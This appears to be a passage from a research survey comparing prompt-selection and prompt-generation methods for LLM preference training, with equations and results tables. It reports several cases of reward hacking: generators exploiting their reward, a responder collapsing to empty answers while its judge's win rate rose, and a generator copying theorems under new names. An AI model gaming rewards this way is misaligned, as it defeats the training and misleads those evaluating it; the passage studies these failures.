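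The argument matters less for eva and the safety systems because they already start from existing prompts. It remains unclear how far they can rewrite those prompts before the originals stop helping.

### The reply from closed-loop training

Supporters of data-free training can point to J-Zero, whose smaller Qwen model improved through all ten iterations without outside prompts. The information theorem doesn't rule this out, because J-Zero's judge began as a ready-made reward model. Ten iterations may also be too few for degeneration to appear. In SGS, the generator's problems degenerated only after roughly a hundred rounds, although an SGS round and a J-Zero iteration aren't the same amount of training.

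A stronger reply is that closed loops fail because of poor rewards and filters, which developers can fix without adding data. Bailey and colleagues blame the plateau on generators that exploit their reward. Their Guide kept the problems clean even though it came from the same base model as the generator and responder. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the filter on generated tasks mattered more for stability than reward design. Bailey and colleagues add that people often learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own answers imperfectly.

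SGS only partly supports this reply. The Guide prevented the degeneration, but most of the improvement in theorem proving came from showing the generator real targets.

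## The view that random or fixed prompts do as well

Most of the systems described so far assume that a model learns much more from some prompts than from others, and that a developer can tell which ones. Skeptics mainly doubt the second assumption. Their evidence comes from studies that select among existing prompts, or among responses to them, rather than generating new prompts. If careful selection works no better than random selection, the signals that guide many prompt generators may be of little use.

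### Random selection in online DPO

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested this in online DPO, with a judge labeling pairs of the current model's responses. They compared random sampling with active preference learning, which spends the same number of labels on pairs that should be more informative. Their active rule first estimates the entropy of the model's responses to each prompt from $M$ samples:

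$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big).$$

A prompt scores high if the model gives its own responses a low probability, which suggests that it has no settled answer. The rule then takes the highest-scoring prompts and picks the response pairs with the largest margin $|s(y_1)-s(y_2)|$, where $s$ is the DPO policy's implicit reward.

The responders were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, Oh and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback or from the harmlessness or helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, to three sizes of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge labeled the training pairs and measured the trained responder's final win rate against its starting version.

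Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, responder and judge. It won all six with a GPT-5 judge, shown here in percent:

| Task | Responder | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
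| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |

A score of 50% means no improvement, so the judge detected no gain from active selection in two of these runs. Each cycle of choosing, labeling and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 for random sampling.

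Oh and colleagues attribute this to the strength of modern base models. In their account, the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so preference training mostly adjusts its style, and almost any varied sample of its own responses is enough for that. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and don't test it separately.

Active selection may have made training more stable, but the evidence is weak. Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on standard benchmarks, because the win rate could be badly misleading. In one case, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random sampling and in three with active selection. Each average covers only three runs, and a single collapsed run can cause a drop that large. The benefit also appeared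 mostly with the weaker judges.

### Why this rule may choose badly

Active selection loses with GPT-5 judges, which suggests a problem with this particular selection rule. The weight of a pair in a DPO update is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model already ranks the pair correctly. The weight is 0.5 for a pair with no margin. For a pair with a margin of 3, it is 0.05 if the model's ranking is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. By this measure, choosing pairs with large margins helps only if the model ranks those pairs wrongly more than half the time.

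Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, make a similar point about APLP, the method on which Oh and colleagues based their rule. Choosing pairs with large margins can find mistakes early in training, when the model's implied rewards are inaccurate, but later it mostly selects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In Lin and colleagues' tests, APLP did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B.

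The negative result therefore doesn't apply directly to eva, which selects prompts for a wide gap in the judge's scores, regardless of how the responder itself ranks the responses. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule. They also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### The harm from very hard examples

A second line of evidence suggests that seeking out difficult examples can do harm. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a preference dataset in half, trained models with DPO on one half, and measured their loss on each example in the other. A high loss means the model ranks the two responses wrongly or only just correctly. The order in which models learned the examples was much the same across repeated runs, so difficulty seems to be a fairly stable property of an example.

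They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with and without the hard examples. On UltraFeedback, including the hardest half lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Presenting the easy examples in order of difficulty made little difference, so the gain came from leaving the hard ones out.

Wrong labels are an obvious possible reason why hard examples hurt training. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of examples, which didn't help, and concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. This rules out labels that are mostly wrong, but not labels that are wrong half the time, since flipping those would still leave half of them wrong. A better check was to correct only the labels that disagreed with a reward model. That raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval only from 15.1% to 15.4%, while dropping the harder half of the examples raised it to 27.1%.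 However, the 15.1% baseline comes from another group's paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of the larger gain.

Gao and colleagues think the hard examples exceed the model's capacity. In their tests on Qwen2.5 models, training worked best on the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

These results don't support random selection, because using the easier half beat using everything. They suggest a risk in generators that keep making prompts harder, but only indirectly, because difficulty here means how hard it is to tell which response is better. A very hard prompt can still produce one good response and one obviously bad one.

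*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends pairs with a small gap in implied reward because they produce larger updates. Gao and colleagues' loss rises as that gap shrinks or turns negative, so the two measures are closely related. Both papers could be right if pairs with a gap near zero are useful and pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way are harmful, but neither study tests this.

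### Selection methods that report gains

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) choose prompts by how much preferences vary among the responses to each prompt. They sample five responses to a prompt, use a reward model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others, and take the variance of those probabilities. This variance is near 0 when the responses are about equally good and reaches 0.25 when every comparison is one-sided. They prove that the DPO update from a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance. A low-variance prompt therefore can't change the model much, although the update from a high-variance prompt may still be in the wrong direction.

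Training on the half of prompts with the highest preference variance beat training on a random half in all four combinations of two models and two datasets, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 1.2 to 2.4 on Arena-Hard. Guo and colleagues also tried choosing prompts by the largest gap between any two responses, which is eva's offline measure. This did worse than choosing by preference variance in all six comparisons, and in two of them its length-controlled win rate was below that of the lowest-variance half.

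Their most striking result is that the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate than the full dataset, 37.0% against a peak of 36.5%. But they didn't train on a random 10%, so the result could mean that any tenth of UltraFeedback is enough.

ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, looks for pairs that would change the model in new ways. For each pair it computes $g = \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)$, the direction in which a label would push the model's weights, and picks the pair with the largest

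$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g},$$

where $V$ sums $gg^{\top}$ over the pairs already chosen. Suppose 100 of those pairs pushed the weights in one direction and a single pair pushed them in another, unrelated one. A new pair would score 0.1 if it repeated the common direction and 1 if it repeated the rare one. To keep this affordable, Lin and colleagues compute gradients for a small set of added weights, compress them to 8,192 numbers and scale them to equal length, so that short responses don't get an advantage.

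In each iteration, their system writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selects 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labeling. They tested it on summarization and long-form question answering with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. It generally earned higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier active methods. In one test, however, the methods performed similarly by the last iteration. Lin and colleagues say this tends to happen with larger models, which fits Oh and colleagues' explanation.

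Lin and colleagues used the same reward model to supply the labels and grade the results. For question answering, it was the DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. With that judge, some responders reached win rates above 90% while losing general ability. Lin and colleagues don't report a similar check. Their models may have had less chance to exploit the judge with so few labels, but higher rewards from it are weak evidence of better answers.

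*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct counterexample, because one of its baselines combines entropy with the model's certainty about its preferences, much like Oh and colleagues' rule. After four rounds on GSM8K's word problems, this baseline raised one model's accuracy from 23.5% to 39.4%, while random selection raised it to 34.6%. On the harder MATH problems, the two methods were equally accurate after the first round. These problems have correct answers, so a label carries factual information as well as a judgment of style.

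### Budgets, labeling costs and baselines

Much of the disagreement comes from how many labels each study used, because selecting prompts can help more when the sample is small. Oh and colleagues' settings imply about 10,000 labeled pairs per run, while Lin and colleagues label 50 at a time. If 1% of a pool concerns tax questions, 50 random draws have a 60% chance of missing the topic, while 10,000 draws have almost no chance of missing it.

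The source of the labels matters as much. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) assume that generating responses is cheap and human labels are expensive, so they generate many responses to each prompt and have people compare only the most informative pairs. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and use these bounds to decide which pairs to label. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single matrix. They report that this method needs fewer labels than common alternatives on movie reviews and HH-RLHF.

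If each cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size Oh and colleagues used, their twentyfold slowdown from active selection amounts to less than three seconds of extra computing per pair. That is long compared with the time an automatic judge takes to label a pair, but very short compared with the time a human annotator takes. Most prompt generators work with automatic judges, so the skeptical results apply more closely to them.

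A gain over random selection can also reflect a poorly tuned baseline. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, checked this on mathematics problems with definite answers. At each step, their filter predicts how often the model will solve each of 24 problems, then selects the six closest to 50% plus two random ones for training. With the same number of generated tokens, the filter improved accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, with no significant gain on four others. Doubling the learning rate at the start of training brought the ordinary method to within half a point of the filter on the two models that had improved. With twice the training on the first model, the filter's lead shrank to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

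The filter mostly helped when the model was likely to fail more than half of the available problems, so that aiming for a 50% chance of success made training easier. When Singh and colleagues aimed for 25%, the gain disappeared. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' warning about difficulty, even though the two studies used different training algorithms and measures.

### Coverage and generated prompts

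Random selection tends to produce a subset that resembles the whole pool, an advantage that selection by difficulty score lacks. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, studied this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers. On three question-answering datasets, random samples often matched or beat samples chosen by five difficulty scores. The more a subset's mix of topics differed from that of the full data, the worse the trained model did, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many selection methods did worse than random selection when choosing large sets from large pools.

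Pandia and colleagues then grouped examples into clusters by content and took one from each. On the narrow datasets, this worked about as well as random sampling. On Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of task, a 5% sample chosen this way scored 62.6% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% for a random 5% sample and 62.2% for the full data. But the random sample did better on a programming test. Choosing the hardest example in each cluster didn't improve the results further.

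For prompt generation, these studies weaken the case for choosing prompts by informativeness, at least when labels are cheap and the pool is varied. Eva's rewriting might work as well from a random starting set, which Ye and colleagues' own comparisons test more directly. The selection studies don't test whether rewriting itself helps. A generator might add kinds of requests that the pool lacks, which selection can't do. But it can also reduce coverage, as eva may have done when its prompts drifted toward mathematics and code.

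The skeptical case is weakest for safety training against attackers. Random sampling works when useful prompts are common, but successful attacks on a well-trained defender are rare. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, only about one in 16 random batches of 64 attacks will contain a success. Oh and colleagues' harmlessness tests don't address this problem because they measured win rates on ordinary prompts, not resistance to an attacker who adapts.

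## What the prompt generator should be rewarded for

The studies of selection show that a badly chosen signal can do worse than random choice. The signal matters even more for a generator that learns, because it will write more and more of whatever earns it reward. In most proposals, the responder answers a prompt several times, a judge or a program scores the answers, and the generator's reward is some function of those scores.

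### The candidate rewards

Let the scores be $r_1,\dots,r_n$, each between 0 and 1, with average $\bar r$. The simplest reward is $1-\bar r$, which is highest on prompts where the responder does worst. J-Zero trains its generator on this quantity minus a penalty for repetition.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, adapted it to coding puzzles, which the responder either solves or doesn't. If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the generator earns

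$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Impossible and trivial puzzles now earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but with eight attempts, the highest reward, 7/8, goes to a puzzle that the responder solves only once. In preference training, the exception for $p=0$ would rarely apply because a reward model rarely gives every response a score of exactly 0, so the formula would usually reduce to $1-\bar r$.

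Regret is $r^\star-\bar r$, where $r^\star$ is the score of the best possible response. Eva estimates regret as the best sampled score minus either the average or the worst. Ye and colleagues also tried the best score minus the second best.

Another group of rewards measures how much the responder's scores vary. For pass-or-fail tasks, the usual choice is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the responder's pass rate. This reward peaks when the responder succeeds half the time. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) call it learnability in *No Regrets* and suggest using the variance of the rewards when scores are graded. SPICE, which writes questions from documents, uses a bell-shaped function of the variance that also peaks at a 50% pass rate.

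### Four prompts under each reward

These invented scores show where the rewards differ. The easy prompt asks for 3 kilometers in meters. The impossible one asks for a 50-word poem that is 20 words long. The prompt at the edge of the responder's ability asks for an explanation of mortgages that a ten-year-old could follow. The ambiguous one asks for "a short introduction to Jordan". The responder writes four equally good introductions to the country, but the judge sometimes assumes Jordan is a person and gives the answer a lower score.

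For the two pass-or-fail rewards, a score of at least 0.5 counts as a pass. The last row assumes that the best possible responses would average 0.96, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.55 if the judge scored them many times.

| Reward | Easy: 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.90 | Impossible: 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 | Edge: 0.90, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | Ambiguous: 0.90, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\bar r$ | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.50 | impossible |
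| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | edge |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | ambiguous |
| Variance | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.125 | ambiguous |
| Best minus worst | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.80 | ambiguous |
| Best minus average | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.40 | edge |
| Best minus second best | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | edge |
| True regret | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 | edge |

Only $1-\bar r$ favors the impossible poem. The ambiguous prompt is harder to screen out. Three of the rewards rank it first, and best minus average ranks it almost level with the mortgage prompt, although its true regret is a tenth as large. Best minus second best does well here because two of the Jordan answers happened to get high scores, and it would have failed too if only one had.

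The estimates differ from true regret on the Jordan prompt because they use the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose equally good responses receive normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of four scores will exceed the mean by about $1.03\sigma$ on average, and the highest of six by about $1.27\sigma$, even though there is nothing to learn. Drawing more responses increases this error. On the mortgage prompt, more responses help because they improve the chance of finding a really good one, so no single sample size is right for both prompts.

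Ye and colleagues acknowledge a different error, which comes from using the best sampled response in place of the optimal one, and they expect it to shrink as the responder improves. The error from an erratic judge may not shrink, and could eventually become the larger of the two. For example, the gap on the mortgage prompt closes as the responder learns to explain mortgages, but the gap on the Jordan prompt stays wide.

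Scoring each answer several times would help if the judge is a prompted language model whose verdict changes from one call to the next, but not if it is an ordinary reward model, which always gives the same text the same score. The regret on the Jordan prompt is high when measured with that reward model's scores, since some answers earn 0.90. It is low only when measured by the human preferences the model is supposed to predict. Eva's theory assumes that the model's scores match those preferences.

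### Total gain and immediate gain

Regret and spread also differ when the judge is perfect. If the responder solves a solvable pass-or-fail task with probability $p$, the task's regret is $1-p$ and its learnability, a measure of spread, is $p(1-p)$. A task that the responder solves 1% of the time has a regret of 0.99 and a learnability of 0.0099, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 for a task it solves half the time.

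The formula for the ideal policy in ordinary preference training explains the difference. With the current responder as the reference and a strong penalty $\beta$ on drift, so that the update is small, the average reward on a prompt rises by approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r)}{\beta}.$$

Variance measures how much the responder can gain on a prompt from the next small update, and regret measures how much it could gain in total. Variance is a good reward when the generator gets fresh scores every few updates, but regret makes more sense when training on each set of prompts is long.

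J-Zero selects tasks whose scores are widely spread. Chu and colleagues justify this choice with a related proof that a task's reward variance sets a lower bound on the expected improvement from training on it.

Eva's estimates turn out to lie between regret and learnability. With $n$ pass-or-fail attempts, the expected value of best minus average is

$$1-(1-p)^n-p.$$

If each attempt independently passes with probability $p$, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the expected best score minus the mean score is $p(1-p)$ for two attempts. As the number of attempts $n$ grows, this difference approaches $1-p$ for any solvable task. With six attempts, it peaks at a success rate of about 30%. The expected best score minus the worst score peaks at 50% for any $n$, but with six attempts it stays above 0.7 for every success rate from 20% to 80%. It therefore mainly separates tasks with mixed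 results from those the responder nearly always passes or fails.

### Regret estimates in simulated environments

Before language models, researchers applied regret mostly to agents in mazes and similar worlds, where they could sometimes calculate it. Rutherford and colleagues used such calculations to check two popular estimates of regret. Maximum Monte Carlo is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the return its value network predicts, averaged over the episode. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent does better than the network predicted.

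They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also gave high priority to levels the robot had already mastered. The training sets these estimates produced were therefore full of solved levels. On average, the robot succeeded on 84% to 97% of attempts, and learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25.

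Choosing levels directly by $p(1-p)$ gave an average learnability of 0.22 and a success rate of 59%. Agents trained this way did better on their worst levels than agents trained with the regret estimates, in both the single-robot navigation task and the standard maze test.

In this test, regret itself worked better than the estimates of it, as long as every level was solvable. When Rutherford and colleagues used only levels they knew to be solvable and ranked them by $1-p$, which corresponds closely to true regret, the robot performed about as well as it did with learnability. The same score did poorly when they allowed unsolvable levels, because those ranked highest. This is direct evidence against rewarding a generator for low responder scores without checking that its prompts are solvable.

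They suspect that the estimates failed because the robot sees only part of its surroundings, which makes its value network inaccurate. Eva doesn't have that problem, since it has no value network and uses the average of real scores. But the study shows that a plausible estimate of regret can be nearly unrelated to true regret. Ye and colleagues judge their estimates by how well the trained responder performs, without comparing them with true regret. Drawing several hundred responses to a sample of prompts would give a closer approximation to check the estimates against, at least as measured by the reward model.

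### Eva's comparison on Arena-Hard

Ye and colleagues ran one round of eva with each of eight ways of weighting the prompts to be rewritten. Every run started from the same Gemma-2-9B-it model, which had already had a first round of DPO.

| Weight | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before eva | 51.6 | 8.66 | 55.0 |
| Uniform | 57.5 | 8.71 | 53.4 |
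| Average score | 58.5 | 8.76 | 55.0 |
| Inverse of average score | 56.7 | 8.79 | 55.0 |
| Variance | 54.8 | 8.66 | 54.6 |
| Inverse of best minus worst | 52.3 | 8.64 | 53.8 |
| Best minus average | 60.0 | 8.85 | 56.0 |
| Best minus second best | 60.0 | 8.86 | 56.0 |
| Best minus worst | 60.1 | 8.90 | 55.4 |

Rewriting prompts chosen at random produced 5.9 points of the 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard, and choosing them by the gap between their best and worst response scores added the other 2.6. Choosing by the inverse of the average score, which favors prompts on which the responder does badly, much like $1-\bar r$, scored slightly below random choice. Choosing by the inverse of the best-to-worst gap, which favors prompts whose responses nearly tie, removed almost all of the gain.

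The low result for variance is strange, because variance and the gap between the best and worst scores should usually rank prompts alike. With six responses and a gap of $R$, the variance must lie between $R^2/12$ and $R^2/4$, so a prompt whose gap is more than 1.73 times another's must also have the larger variance. Ye and colleagues nevertheless report that the two measures are only weakly correlated. They explain that prompts with the same variance can have very different gaps. This is partly true, but with six responses the larger gap can be at most 1.73 times the smaller. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have about the same variance as three scores of 0.73 and three of 0.27, though the gaps are 0.80 and 0.46.

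The lower score from drawing prompts by variance doesn't seem to come from concentrating on fewer prompts either. Variance does concentrate more. If one prompt's gap is four times another's, it is four times as likely to be drawn by best minus worst and about sixteen times as likely by variance. But when Ye and colleagues took only the prompts with the widest gaps, which is more concentrated still, the responder scored 59.5%. If the two measures rank prompts similarly, concentration alone should have put the score for variance between 59.5% and 60.1%, not at 54.8%.

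Noise could account for much of the difference. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 57% has a standard error of about 2.2 points if each prompt is a win or a loss. With independent errors of that size, the best and worst of eight equally good methods would differ by about 6 points on average, compared with the actual difference of 7.8. All the models answered the same prompts, which should cancel some of the error. But Ye and colleagues list a single random seed, and repeated training runs would also vary.

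The three regret estimates came within 0.1 points of each other, which suggests that the noise is smaller, though this could be luck. On AlpacaEval, variance scores only 0.8 points lower than best minus worst. In Guo and colleagues' tests of prompt selection, variance instead beat the largest gap, though they measured the variance of preferences, not of rewards. The evidence supports avoiding prompts whose responses all score alike, but doesn't establish which measure of spread is best.

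### Rewards for questions with definite answers

Liu, Jin and colleagues compared four rewards for the generator in SPICE, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They tested their own reward, Absolute Zero's, a threshold reward that gives 1 to any question with mixed results, and R-Zero's, which peaks when half of the responses agree with the most common answer. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

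| Generator's reward | Overall | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 44.9 | 50.6 | 35.0 |
| R-Zero | 43.6 | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| Threshold | 41.4 | 48.6 | 31.6 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 48.2 | 30.8 |

The two rewards that aim for an even split did best. With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's formula gives 0.88 to a question the responder answers correctly once and 0.50 to one it answers correctly half the time. SPICE's formula gives 0.37 and 1 to the same two questions. A single success in eight is often a lucky guess, so a reward that peaks there may favor questions from which the responder learns little. SPICE's formula can also reward questions the responder is only guessing at, because many of its questions are multiple choice with four options. Guessing succeeds on those a quarter of the time, and the formula gives that success rate 0.82.

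The size of the lead is uncertain, partly because the overall figures don't all follow from the averages beside them. With seven mathematics tests and four general ones, the overall figure for Absolute Zero's reward should be 41.9, which would cut the variance reward's lead from 4.2 points to 3.0. The 40.7 and the 30.8 also exactly match the averages that Liu, Jin and colleagues report elsewhere for the separate Absolute Zero system, which trains on code and uses no documents. If they reused those figures, the comparison with Absolute Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

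### Rewarding the effect on the responder

Two prompts can have identical scores and teach different things. A logic riddle and a question about tax might both have a wide spread, but only one is useful to a responder whose users ask about tax. *CompassPlay* (2026), from September 2026, rewards the generator for this difference. It starts with a few reference problems that represent what the responder should get better at. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ be the responder's loss on their solutions, $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of that loss, and $g(x)$ the gradient of the loss on a verified solution to a new task $x$. A small training step on $x$, of size $\eta$, lowers the reference loss by about

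$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}\big(\theta-\eta\, g(x)\big)\;\approx\;\eta\,\langle g(x),\, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle.$$

The inner product also grows with the length of $g(x)$, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if the task pushes the weights in the same direction as the reference problems, 0 if the directions are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Only tasks that the responder solves in some but not all attempts can earn this reward.

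The main experiment followed Absolute Zero's training recipe, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model in both roles. The reference was 32 problems from the MATH training set, and the generator never saw them. It still wrote only coding tasks. These are average accuracies over the last quarter of training, in percent, with standard deviations across three runs where available:

| Generator's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
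|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None: only the responder role trains | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

Gradient alignment's 1.5-point gain over the difficulty reward in coding is large compared with the variation between runs, but its 2.7-point gain in mathematics is less certain. Gradient alignment also benefited from 32 mathematics problems that the difficulty reward didn't use, and each of its steps took 37% longer. With 69 GPU-hours for each method, gradient alignment led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

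The second row of the table gives reason for caution about the difficulty reward, since training the generator on difficulty added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics compared with that single run. Zhao and colleagues had found a similarly modest gain of 1.4 points overall in their own test, and concluded that training the generator may not be the most critical part of their system for now.

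A more direct approach, used by an earlier method called SOAR, is to train a copy of the responder on a group of new tasks and see whether it improves on the reference problems. *CompassPlay* reports a reimplementation of SOAR that took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, compared with 95 for 200 steps of gradient alignment. The resulting model scored below the untrained model on both subjects. This was a single run with five departures from the original recipe, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works.

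In theorem proving, gradient alignment opened a new loophole. The reference was the responder's own proof of a theorem that the generator could see, and the generator learned to copy the theorem under new names. By iteration 75, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed cut this to under 0.5%. In one run of each, the responder proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems with the corrected reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The corrected reward matched the difficulty reward's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours.

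*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) offers some further support for gradient-based rewards, though with a model of only 1 million parameters. Its generator writes programs. The reward combines the gradient on each program with the recent movement of the model's weights, so it needs no reference problems. Reversing the reward's sign left the model worse than one with random weights.

Gradient alignment would need some changes to work in preference training, because an open-ended prompt has no verified solution. One option is to compare the DPO gradient from a prompt's best and worst responses with a reference gradient from a small set of pairs that people have labeled carefully. This might also solve the problem with the Jordan prompt. If the judge ranks those answers arbitrarily, the resulting gradient should have no consistent relation to the reference gradient, and a wide spread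 of scores would no longer be enough to earn a reward. *CompassPlay* tests only code and proofs, so whether the signal would still be useful with a noisy judge is an open question.

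## Whether adaptive prompts beat fixed ones in controlled comparisons

A prompt generator that adapts to the responder takes more compute to run than a fixed list of prompts, so it is worth using only if it produces a better responder. Only a few experiments test this against a control, and most of them change several things at once. The two that change little besides the adaptation find a modest advantage for adaptive prompts.

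### Why theory leaves the question open

Take the standard objective with any prompt distribution $p$, and let $\pi^*$ be its ideal solution, the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt, and then averaging over prompts, gives

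$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

$$\text{objective} = \text{constant} - \beta\sum_x p(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The constant depends on $p$ but not on the responder. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. A responder that can set its answers to each prompt separately therefore does best by matching $\pi^*$ on every prompt that $p$ includes, regardless of how often each one appears.

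The second line also shows why $p$ matters when capacity is limited. If the responder can't bring every divergence to zero, $p(x)$ determines how heavily an error on prompt $x$ counts. Giving tax questions nine times the weight of poems, for example, would lead to larger errors on poems. Limited training time and prompts outside $p$ are the other reasons the ideal result is inconclusive for real networks.

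One exception applies even in the ideal case. The number of rounds that include a prompt affects the result if the penalty is tied to the latest model instead of a frozen one, as in GPO, because $k$ rounds on the same prompt then lead to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(kr/\beta)$, up to a constant.

Adaptive prompts could help in several ways, but a longer list of fixed prompts or a longer training run might help in the same ways. Only experiments can show which works better for a given budget.

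### Eva against its controls

Ye and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They took a Gemma-2-9B-it responder that had completed one round of DPO and gave it a second round on different sets of prompts.

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 8.66 | 55.0 |
| Original prompts, drawn by reward gap | 55.3 | 8.69 | 54.2 |
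| Original prompts with the widest gaps | 56.1 | 8.68 | 54.1 |
| Rewrites of prompts chosen at random | 57.5 | 8.71 | 53.4 |
| New human prompts | 59.8 | 8.64 | 55.7 |
| Eva: rewrites of prompts drawn by gap | 60.1 | 8.90 | 55.4 |

Random rewriting achieves about 70% of eva's gain on Arena-Hard, so most of the gain doesn't require an adaptive signal. New human prompts, which also don't adapt to the responder, achieve 96% of the gain.

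These shares are uncertain. Each Arena-Hard score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.1 points if their errors are independent. That is larger than eva's 2.6-point lead over random rewriting. Some of the error cancels because the models answer the same 500 questions, but their results would need a correlation of about 0.8 across questions for the lead to be statistically significant. Raising the score for random rewriting by one standard error would increase its share of the gain to 95%, and lowering it by one standard error would reduce the share to 44%.

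The share of eva's gain that random rewriting achieves also depends on the benchmark. On MT-Bench it is only about a fifth, although that test has just 80 conversations. On AlpacaEval, random rewriting lowers the score by 1.6 points, while eva raises it by 0.3. Eva beats random rewriting on all three benchmarks, so a lucky set of test questions is less likely to explain its advantage. But all three test the same two trained models, so eva's training run may have gone well by chance. The reward gap is probably somewhat informative, since rewriting mainly the prompts with narrow gaps removed almost all of the gain.

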